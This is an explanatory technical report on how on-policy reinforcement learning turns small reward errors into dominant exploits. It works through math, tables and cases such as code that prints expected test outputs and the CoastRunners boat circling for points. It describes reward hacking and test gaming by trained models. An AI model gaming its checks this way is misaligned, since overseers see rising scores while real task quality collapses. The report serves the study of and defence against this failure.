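# How on-policy sampling amplifies reward errors into self-reinforcing exploitation

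## What is on-policy sampling, and what counts as a reward error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more common. In many of these systems, the training data comes from the system's own current behaviour, which is called on-policy sampling. If the scoring is mistakenly generous to some behaviour, the system produces more of it. The next batch of data then contains more of that behaviour, so the system receives the inflated score more often.

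### The training cycle

A policy is the learner's probability distribution over actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and, in the simplest treatment, the action is a whole response. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of unreliable reward signals, describes the training cycle as "sample a completion, verify it, and update". The policy produces a batch of responses, a scoring system assigns each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. The adjusted policy then produces the next batch. A training run often goes through thousands or millions of batches, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

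Policies of this kind usually get their probabilities from the softmax function. Each action a has a number z_a, called its logit, and the probability of the action is

π(a) = exp(z_a) / (sum of exp(z_b) over all actions b)

The probabilities sum to one, so one action's probability can rise only if others fall. No probability is ever exactly zero, so even a very odd response has some chance of being sampled.

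The simplest update rule is REINFORCE. Suppose the policy samples action a and receives reward r. The rule changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number, ∇ log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that makes a more likely, and b is the baseline. The step makes the sampled action more likely if the reward r is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. When every action has its own logit, the step changes the sampled action's logit by α(r − b)(1 − π(a)) and the logit of each other action c by −α(r − b)π(c).

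The usual baseline is an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it does not change the expected update, because the action probabilities must sum to one, so adding the same amount to every action's reward has no effect on average. A good baseline does reduce noise. With positive rewards and no baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled action, good or bad, and only differences in the size of these pushes, averaged over many samples, distinguish the good actions from the bad.

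An action's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward in the same situation. (In tasks with several steps, the reward is replaced by the return, which is the total reward that follows the action.) An action's advantage can therefore change even when its reward stays the same. A response with a reward of 0.8 has a positive advantage while the policy averages 0.5 and a negative one once the policy averages 0.9.

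For language models the common version of all this is now Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in training a mathematical language model. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the average reward. GRPO does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times per question in *DeepSeekMath*), and response i gets the advantage

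A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in that group. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation also has a side effect that matters for small reward errors: it stretches small differences in reward and shrinks large ones to a common scale. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note in their survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks.

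### Where the data come from

In on-policy learning, each version of the policy learns from data it collected itself. In off-policy learning, a different policy can collect the data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the policy being learned the target policy and the one generating the data the behaviour policy, which may be a human demonstrator or a conventional controller. Off-policy methods commonly train on a replay buffer, which stores experience from all earlier versions of the policy. The textbook describes on-policy methods as generally simpler to implement and more reliable, which helps explain their popularity.

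Fixed-dataset learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, uses data collected once, and training never adds to them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) recommends considering it where live trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare or autonomous driving. Its main feature for this report is that the learner's updates cannot change what it trains on next.

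*DeepSeekMath* describes two methods that differ only in which model generates the training data. Rejection sampling fine-tuning generates answers with the starting model, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them. The online version applies the same filter to answers from the current model.

PPO and GRPO are not strictly on-policy when they take several update steps on one batch, because after the first step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. Both methods limit how much the objective can improve as the policy moves away from the one that produced the batch. This still counts as on-policy sampling here because each batch comes from the policy that is about to be updated.

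### True reward, proxy reward, and the ways they differ

The true reward is the score the designer intends, and the proxy reward is the score that training uses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward error as a case where the two rewards differ for a prompt and response. This report uses the same definition. An action is overrewarded if its proxy reward exceeds its true reward. An exploit is an overrewarded action with low true reward that training can reinforce.

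Proxies are hard to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each response, for instance by comparing a final answer with a key or by running code against tests. Despite the name, the proxy often differs from the true reward in RLVR too. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics graders usually ignore the intermediate steps and that unit tests are inherently incomplete. The true reward also depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wants valid reasoning, the verifier should reject a correct answer reached through a mistake.

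A verifier that only accepts or rejects can make two kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each with its own rate. A false negative is a right response that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" and the program compares the text character by character. Rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly this way. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. For example, language models acting as judges have approved a response that consists of a single colon.

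An error in either direction can be random or follow a pattern, and the difference matters a great deal. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. For example, a grader might click the wrong button one time in twenty, whatever is on the screen. The learner can't make that mistake more or less frequent, so the error rates stay constant through training.

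A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response. A common example is a gap in a test suite. If the tests for a sorting function never include a list with repeated entries, a program that deletes duplicates passes every time, so its undeserved reward does not average out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such gaps in MBPP, a public set of short programming tasks with about 3 tests each; an extended version has about 105 per task. The learner can exploit a systematic error if it can produce the property that triggers the error. As it does so more often, the verifier's false positive rate rises even though the verifier itself has not changed.

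A wrong entry in an answer key is a systematic error by the definition above, even if it began as a random slip, because it rewards the same wrong answer whenever the question comes up.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes every stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected value. A rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of a given base policy,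 such as typical human driving in a traffic task. Skalse and colleagues' definition deliberately makes no assumption about the path that training takes. Almost any realistic proxy is hackable in their sense, so what matters in practice is which of these harmful changes a learning algorithm will actually make.

### A running example

A simple example is a policy with one prompt and two actions, honest and exploit. The prompt could be a programming task scored by the fraction of tests passed, where the honest response is a decent program with some bugs and the exploit is a program that only prints the expected outputs of the known tests.

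| Action | Proxy reward | True reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 99% |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 1% |

The proxy gives the honest action its true reward of 0.8, but gives the exploit 1.0 when its true reward is zero. Training uses only the proxy reward, which is just 0.2 higher for the exploit. At the start, the policy chooses the exploit 1% of the time, so the average proxy reward is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.802. The exploit therefore has an advantage of 0.198 and the honest action has one of −0.002. The average true reward is 0.792. A policy that always chose the exploit would raise the average proxy reward to 1.0 and lower the average true reward to zero, so the proxy is hackable.

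If GRPO samples 64 responses per group in this example, each group has about a 47% chance of containing at least one exploit. In a group without one, every response scores 0.8, so all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In a group with exactly one exploit, that response gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the 63 honest ones gets about −0.13. The exploit's advantage would be the same if its proxy reward were 0.81 instead of 1.0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

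Early in training, the exploit appears in about one response in a hundred. When it appears, its reward is above average, so the update makes it a little more likely. The next batch comes from the updated policy and tends to contain slightly more exploits, each of which raises the exploit's probability again. With a fixed dataset, the exploit's share of the data would stay constant. Since the probabilities sum to one, the honest action loses what the exploit gains. As the average proxy reward rises towards 1.0, the honest action's reward of 0.8 falls further below it, so sampling an honest response pushes its probability down harder than before. None of these updates use the true reward.

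The learner doesn't need to want reward, or even represent it, for this to happen; the policy in the example is just two logits. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a similar point about policy-gradient methods in general, including REINFORCE and PPO. Turner argues that reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule than as a goal the trained system adopts, because it strengthens whatever produced it, whether or not anything in the system was aiming at reward. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later found that this is not true in general and revised the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The loop requires only the revised claim, with the qualification that the reward must exceed the baseline.

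Whether language models come to pursue reward is a separate, unsettled question. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner classifies nearly all the reward hacking seen so far as unintended solutions to the task, such as hard-coded answers to unit tests. He also concedes that language models already know what reward is when they start reinforcement learning, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. One commenter replies that models such as OpenAI's o3 already aim at "solving the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended. Such a motive could well make exploits more common at the start, but the update rule is the same with or without it. In Zhang's experiment, the wrong programs that passed the thin test suites looked like honest attempts, and they earned full reward.

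## How does a small excess reward become the dominant behaviour?

In the running example, the exploit starts with a lead of 0.2 in proxy reward and a 1% share of the samples. One REINFORCE step barely changes that share. We can see where many steps lead by averaging the step over everything the policy might sample and following how the policy changes over time under that average.

### From one update to a rate of change

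Consider the logit of one action, a. The REINFORCE step moves it by α(r(a) − b)(1 − π(a)) when the policy samples a, and by −α(r(c) − b)π(a) when it samples another action c. If we weight each case by its probability and add them up, the baseline b cancels. The average change is απ(a)(r(a) − V), where V is the policy's current average proxy reward. When the learning rate α is small, many steps blend into a smooth motion. Counting time t as the number of updates multiplied by α gives

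dz_a/dt = π(a)(r(a) − V)

This is the plain policy gradient for a softmax policy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on it. The term in brackets is the advantage, and the factor π(a) in front of it creates the feedback. An action sampled twice as often gets twice as many updates, so its logit changes twice as fast for the same advantage. If the advantage is positive, each update also makes the action more likely to be sampled again.

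The softmax then adds a second factor of π(a). An action's probability changes at a rate equal to π(a) times the difference between its own logit's rate of change and the probability-weighted average rate across all logits. Under the plain gradient, a rare action's probability therefore grows at a rate that scales roughly with the square of that probability.

The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, where the plain version measures how much it changes the parameters. With one logit per action, this removes the first factor of π(a). The logit then moves at a rate of r(a) − V (up to a constant shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the softmax), and the probabilities follow

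dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − V)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how a strategy spreads through a population when its payoff is above average. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared the two equations in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* and concluded that the plain gradient is slow with rare actions because of the extra π(a).

The replicator equation is easier to solve, but the plain gradient is closer to what PPO and GRPO compute. The plain gradient is also more practical to estimate from samples. Estimating a replicator-type update requires dividing each sampled action's advantage by the probability of sampling it, so the advantage of an action with a 1% share is multiplied by 100 when that action is sampled. In the plain gradient, the factor π(a) cancels this division. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*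 (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) showed that the replicator-type update has higher variance for this reason.

### The running example through time

If the policy chooses the exploit with probability x, the average proxy reward is V = 0.8 + 0.2x. The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.2(1 − x), and the honest action's advantage is −0.2x.

Under the natural gradient, the replicator equation becomes

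dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x)

This is the logistic curve, familiar from the spread of epidemics. The odds of the exploit, x/(1 − x), grow exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 5 units of time. They start at 1 to 99, become even at about t = 23 and reach 99 to 1 at about t = 46.

Under the plain gradient, the exploit's logit rises at 0.2x(1 − x) and the honest logit falls at the same rate. The difference between them widens at 0.4x(1 − x), and so

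dx/dt = 0.4x²(1 − x)²

Going from x₀ to x takes a time of (F(x) − F(x₀))/0.4, where F(x) = 1/(1 − x) − 1/x + 2 ln(x/(1 − x)). The exploit reaches 50% at about t = 270 and 99% at about t = 541. At the learning rate of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues used, t = 270 is about 680 updates.

| Exploit's share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Time (natural gradient) | Time (plain gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
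| 1% | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.820 | 0.720 | 12 | 237 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.400 | 23 | 270 |
| 90% | 0.980 | 0.080 | 34 | 304 |
| 99% | 0.998 | 0.008 | 46 | 541 |

Each percentage point that the exploit gains raises the average proxy reward by 0.002 and lowers the average true reward by 0.008, so anyone who watches only the proxy sees the run improve at every step.

Under the plain gradient, the exploit spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Its share of responses takes about 129 time units to double from 1% to 2%, nearly half the time it takes to reach 50%. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only 66 units. Someone who inspected samples at t = 200 would find the exploit in fewer than one response in twenty and could easily conclude that the problem was minor.

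The size of the reward gap affects only how fast the exploit takes over. With a lead of 0.02 instead of 0.2, every time in the table is ten times longer, but the exploit still becomes dominant eventually. The effect of the starting share depends heavily on the update rule. If the exploit starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, it reaches 50% at about t = 46 under the natural gradient, twice as long as before, and at about t = 25,000 under the plain gradient. In a training run of limited length, how often the initial policy samples the exploit can therefore matter more than the size of its excess reward.

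Mei and colleagues proved that the plain softmax gradient, computed exactly, always converges to the action with the highest reward, and that the shortfall in expected reward after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem applies to whichever reward the updates use, so if a faulty proxy gives an exploit the highest reward, the policy is guaranteed to converge to the exploit.

### From single actions to whole behaviours

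A language model's responses share parameters rather than having separate logits, so reinforcing one response changes others. Shang and colleagues derived the equation for a simplified policy in which each response has a list of numerical features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. A response's logit then has the term derived above plus a contribution from every other response, scaled by the other response's probability and advantage and by the overlap between the two responses' features. An exploit that the policy has never sampled can therefore become more likely because the policy sampled a similar one.

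The same equations can also describe competition between habits that span many prompts. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours and let the plain gradient adjust the weights. Each behaviour then acts like a single action whose reward is its average over the training prompts. They prove that the weight of every behaviour with less than the highest average reward goes to zero. (Competition among equally rewarded behaviours follows its own pattern, which comes up later.)

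Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture in a real model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, on transcripts of two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on label-A prompts only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of character. The probability that the model answered as Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical.

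The reward had no errors on this experiment's training prompts, but the result is still relevant because training amplified a whole behaviour, including a refusal habit that never affected the reward. An exploit could presumably bring other habits along in the same way. The evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately built the two characters into the model. Each character also started at about 50%, so the experiment doesn't test slow growth from a 1% share.

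### What dividing by the standard deviation does

In the calculations so far, a small reward error at least has the merit of working slowly. GRPO can remove that protection. Suppose a group of G responses contains one exploit, whose reward exceeds the common reward of all the others by g. The group's mean is g/G above the common reward, which puts the exploit g(G − 1)/G above the mean. The standard deviation comes to g√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives the exploit's advantage:

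A = √(G − 1)

The gap g cancels, which explains the 7.9 in the earlier example with 64 responses. In practice, the cancellation fails for very small gaps because implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula that *Rate or Fate?* analyses. If ε is 0.0001, the advantage in a group of 64 falls by half when the gap shrinks to about 0.0008. A reward error that small would rarely matter under the plain gradient.

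In a group of G responses with k exploits, each exploit gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). That is about 2.6 for 8 exploits out of 64 and exactly 1 for 32, so normalisation reinforces each exploit most strongly when exploits are rare. Once exploits are common, normalisation heavily penalises the few remaining honest responses. A single honest response among 63 exploits gets an advantage of −7.9.

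For very large groups, the running example under this rule follows

dx/dt = 2x^1.5(1 − x)^1.5

*Rate or Fate?* derives the same exponents for GRPO with an error-free verifier. The exploit now reaches 50% at about t = 10 and 99% at about t = 20. The drop from 270 to 10 means little by itself, because engineers tune the learning rate separately for each method. It is more telling to change the reward gap. If the exploit's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, the plain gradient takes about 2,700 units to reach 50% instead of 270, and the normalised version still takes 10. (Groups of 64 are somewhat slower at first, since about half of them contain no exploit.)

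This assumes that the other responses all score the same. If programs that don't use the exploit pass different fractions of the tests and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an excess of 0.002 adds only about 0.02 to the exploit's advantage. Tiny reward errors are therefore most dangerous on prompts where the policy's other responses all earn the same score, either because they all succeed or because they all fail.

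### Crowding out and the cost of a late repair

Suppose the designer corrects the reward so that the exploit earns its true reward of zero. The honest action now earns 0.8 more than the exploit, four times the exploit's earlier advantage. Under the plain gradient, x now falls at a rate of 1.6x²(1 − x)². How long the policy takes to return to 50% depends on how probable the exploit had become before the correction.

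| Exploit's share at the repair | Time back to 50% (plain gradient) | Time back to 50% (natural gradient) | Batches of 64 with at least one honest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 | 6 | 47% |
| 99.9% | 633 | 9 | 6.2% |
| 99.99% | 6,261 | 12 | 0.64% |

Each time the honest share falls by a factor of ten, recovery under the plain gradient takes roughly ten times longer. The reward is now correct and strongly favours the honest action, but there are hardly any honest responses to reinforce. When the exploit's share is 99.99%, only about one batch in 157 contains an honest response (last column). In the other batches, every response scores zero, so GRPO makes no update.

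The plain gradient takes a long time to get that deep. Under the faulty reward it needs about 2,800 units of time to bring the exploit to 99.9% and about 25,300 to reach 99.99%, so in this example returning to 50% always takes less time than reaching the exploit did. The natural gradient reaches 99.99% at about t = 69. Its recovery also looks quick in the table, but those times assume exact averages. A learner working from samples would go through long stretches without sampling an honest response, then sample one and divide its advantage by a probability of 0.0001. Chance effects of this kind can cause problems by themselves, as a later section explains.

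Recovery is also easier with only two actions. After the repair, the exploit has the lower reward, so its advantage is negative and its probability starts falling at once. With a third action, the exploit can keep growing after a partial repair. Suppose the designer lowers the exploit's reward to 0.7, just below the honest action's 0.8, and the third action, gibberish, has a reward of zero. If the policy chooses the exploit 99% of the time, the honest action 0.1% and gibberish 0.9%, the average reward is 0.694. The exploit is still above average because gibberish lowers the average more than the honest action raises it. The exploit's logit rises at about 0.0061, against 0.0001 for the honest action, so the honest action's share shrinks even though its reward is the highest.

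Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. A "corner" is a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action. Near a wrong corner, actions that are even worse give the dominant action a positive advantage. The best action also has a positive advantage, but each action's logit update is scaled by its probability, so the dominant action's update is barely reduced while the best action's is reduced to almost nothing. Escaping can take exponential time.

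The simulations by Mei and colleagues show how severe this can be even when the reward is right from the start. One of their problems has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts with 94% of its probability on the worst. If the best action starts with 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations. If those two shares are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 iterations just to leave the region where it almost always picks the second-best action. The logit equation shows why. The average reward at the start of the slow run is 0.149, so the second-best action's logit rises at 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038, and the best action's at 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009. The second-best action's reward is 0.1 lower, but it is sampled five times as often, so its logit rises faster. By the time it dominates, the best action has an advantage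 of only about 0.1 and very little probability.

In a similar problem with five actions, the policy spent about 8 million iterations around a suboptimal corner. These runs used exact gradients, so unlucky sampling didn't cause the delay. They are consistent with the convergence theorem, which bounds the shortfall by 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If c is 1%, the bound is 10,000/t, which is too loose to be useful until t reaches several thousand. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) named this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. Shang and colleagues later proved that an action with a mediocre reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if it starts out more likely than the best action.

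An exploit can therefore take over for the length of a run without earning the highest proxy reward. It can be enough that the exploit scores above the current average and that the policy already produces it more often than the higher-scoring alternatives.

Hennes and colleagues tested something close to a reward repair, using a game whose payoffs change partway through. A player wins 1 by matching an opponent's coin and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the player first learns heads and then has to unlearn it. The researchers measured regret, the player's shortfall against the best single choice in hindsight. The plain softmax gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with its step size tuned for each game length. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, its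 regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, a step-by-step counterpart of the replicator equation, had nearly constant regret in both versions. The player saw the payoffs of all its actions in every round, so the plain gradient's higher regret came from the factor π(a), not from missing information.

### Language models that stop learning from a prompt

The corner picture is relevant even though a large language model rarely puts 99.99% of its probability on a single response, because the gradient depends on how much the rewards vary. A model could write thousands of differently worded programs that all print the expected outputs. If they all earn the same reward, the policy has no gradient on that prompt.

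Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most

6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. A prompt on which every response earns a terrible score gives as little gradient as one on which every response is perfect. Razin and colleagues show that the same happens with PPO. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves the stuck prompts with a negligible part of it.

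They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the rewards for these prompts. In the two datasets where the problem was clearest, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its average reward during reinforcement learning was 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, it was only 0.05 and 0.16.

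These prompts were stuck because the pretrained models didn't know the task, not because an exploit had displaced other behaviours. But the bound applies to a policy regardless of its history, so it also covers one that has converged on an exploit whose reward the designer has since corrected.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because the correct answer comes from the dataset, whether or not the policy would ever have sampled it. Razin and colleagues found that, on some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on just 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

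## What changes with several steps and a learned critic?

In the examples so far, the policy makes one choice and receives one reward. An agent that plays a game or edits files makes many choices, and each choice affects the situations, or states, that it faces next. Rewards can arrive at any step. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The return from a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

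### More visits, more data

The policy gradient theorem weights each state by how often the policy visits it. In the form that Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023) use in *Beyond Stationarity*, the gradient of the expected return is

sum over states s of d(s) × [sum over actions a of π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a)]

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a there. If every action in every state has its own logit, the one-step equation from the previous section gains one factor:

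dz(s,a)/dt = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)

where A(s,a) is the advantage. Reinforcing an exploit still raises π(a|s). It also makes s a more valuable state to reach, so the policy goes there more often and d(s) rises as well.

Splitting the running example into two steps shows the size of this effect. The agent first decides whether to open the test file, which it initially does 10% of the time. If it does, it initially prints the expected outputs 10% of the time, for a proxy reward of 1.0. In every other case it writes an honest program and gets 0.8, so the exploit still starts out in 1% of episodes. Under the plain gradient with γ = 1, the two probabilities rise together. At about t = 194, each is about 71% and the exploit appears in half of all episodes. If something outside the policy kept the share of episodes with an open file at 10%, the probability of printing the outputs would take about 426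 units of time to reach 71%, and at most a tenth of episodes could ever contain the exploit.

Meanwhile, the policy visits the states that only honest behaviour reaches less often. Klein and colleagues measure this with a distribution mismatch coefficient. For each state, they divide the optimal policy's visit frequency by the current policy's, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Their lower bound on the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to this coefficient. If the current policy reaches some necessary state a thousandth as often as the optimal policy would, the bound is at least a thousand times weaker. Their convergence proof limits the coefficient by assuming that training episodes can begin in any state, which is rarely true of real tasks.

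Losing visits can hurt even when the reward is correct. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained agents in a grid of four rooms. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were in the two rooms next to the start, and a goal worth 1 was in the far room. With one choice of baseline, the policy settled on behaviour that never reached any goal in the time allowed, although the researchers had computed the exact value of every action. (The next section explains what the baseline had to do with it.)

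### How an excess reward moves upstream

An exploit may lie many steps after the choice that makes it possible. Actor-critic methods, which include PPO, pass information back to that choice with the help of a second learned function. The actor is the policy. The critic, V(s), estimates the return from state s. When the agent moves from s to the next state s' and receives reward r, the learner computes the temporal-difference error

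δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

A positive δ means the step turned out better than the critic had estimated. The critic then raises V(s) by a fraction of δ, and the actor makes the action more likely. Using the critic's estimate for one state as part of the training target for another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose state A leads to B, B leads to L, and the agent can circle in L indefinitely. Each lap takes one step and gives a reward of 0.1, although its true reward is zero. The steps from A to B and from B to L give no reward. All value estimates start at zero, γ is 0.99, and each sweep replaces every estimate with r + γV(s'), using the values from the previous sweep.

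| Sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.197 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.34 |
| Limit | 9.80 | 9.90 | 10 |

In the second sweep, the step from B to L has a temporal-difference error of 0.099, even though it earns no reward, so the actor reinforces it. One sweep later the same happens to the step from A to B, and so the actor learns to head for the loop from further and further away.

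The limit for L solves V = 0.1 + γV, which gives 0.1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ = 0.99 and 1 when γ = 0.9. If finishing the task is worth 5, a learner with γ = 0.99 does better to circle and a learner with γ = 0.9 does better to finish. The two options are worth the same at γ = 0.98. Whether an error of 0.1 per step matters beside a task reward of 5 depends on how many times the agent can collect it. With γ = 1 and a limit on episode length, 50 laps earn as much as finishing the task.

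A real critic's estimates change more slowly than the table suggests. With a step size of 0.1, V(L) takes about 693 updates to pass 5. An agent could therefore finish the task reliably for a long time before the critic's estimates began to favour the loop.

PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation, which combines many temporal-difference errors into one estimate. The estimate for a step sums the errors from that step onward, weighting the error l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. With λ = 0, only the immediate error counts, as in the table. With λ = 1, the sum equals the actual return minus V(s), so an excess reward raises the estimate for every earlier action in a single update.

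### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known example of such a loop is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark.

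The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20% higher than human players'. The post is good evidence that the proxy favoured the lagoon, but it gives no learning curve, so it doesn't show how quickly circling spread.

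The targets act as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to explain that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns each state a number, and the reward for each step is γ times the next state's number minus the current state's. With γ = 1, these rewards sum to zero over a full lap of any loop because the boat loses on the return leg whatever it gained on the way out, whereas the lagoon's targets rewarded the boat again on every lap.

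### Errors that new data correct and errors that new data confirm

An actor-critic learner can favour a bad action because the critic overestimates it or because the reward itself is too high. On-policy sampling has opposite effects in the two cases.

Suppose the reward is correct but the critic's estimate for an action is 0.5 too high. The actor makes the action more likely, so the learner soon has many samples of its actual return. With a step size of 0.1, each sample removes a tenth of the remaining error, which falls below 0.05 after 22 updates. The actor then has no reason to keep favouring the action. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback. On-policy sampling is an advantage here, because it collects data exactly where the estimates are too optimistic. (An underestimated action gets less help, since the policy avoids it and collects little data about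 it.)

Suppose the critic begins with an estimate of 1.5 for the exploit in the running example. After 22 updates the estimate is about 1.05, approaching the proxy reward of 1.0. The critic now predicts the proxy reward almost perfectly, but the true reward is zero, so the estimate is still about 1.05 too high. Neither more sampling nor a larger critic will fix this. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which PPO-style methods retrain the critic after each batch to track the current policy's return but leave the reward model unchanged. The critic's targets come from the recorded rewards, so it inherits any errors in them.

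This makes critic error the milder problem in principle. In practice, corrective feedback can fail.

### When the actor outruns the critic

The action with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Suppose two actions are equally good, and an independent coin flip for each makes its estimate either 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The errors average zero, but the higher of the two estimates is on average 0.25 too high.

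Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that actor-critic learners also have this problem, even though they improve the policy by small gradient steps and never take an explicit maximum. They compared the critic's estimates with measured returns while an existing algorithm, DDPG, learned to control two simulated walking robots, and found that the critic clearly overestimated the returns. They describe a feedback loop in which the critic assigns a high value to a poor action and the next update makes the actor more likely to choose it.

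One of their experiments separates the actor's effect from the critic's. Bootstrapped critics often use a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies V(s'). Without one, the estimates became more volatile but still converged as long as the policy stayed fixed. When the policy was also learning from the current critic, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge wildly.

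Fujimoto and colleagues also derived how bootstrapping accumulates errors. If the critic never fully removes its temporal-difference errors δ, it estimates the discounted sum of r − δ instead of the reward r. A leftover δ of −0.1 at every step therefore inflates the estimate by 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.99, just as an excess reward of 0.1 per step would. At any one moment, the two kinds of error can affect the actor in the same way, but further training can shrink δ and not the reward error.

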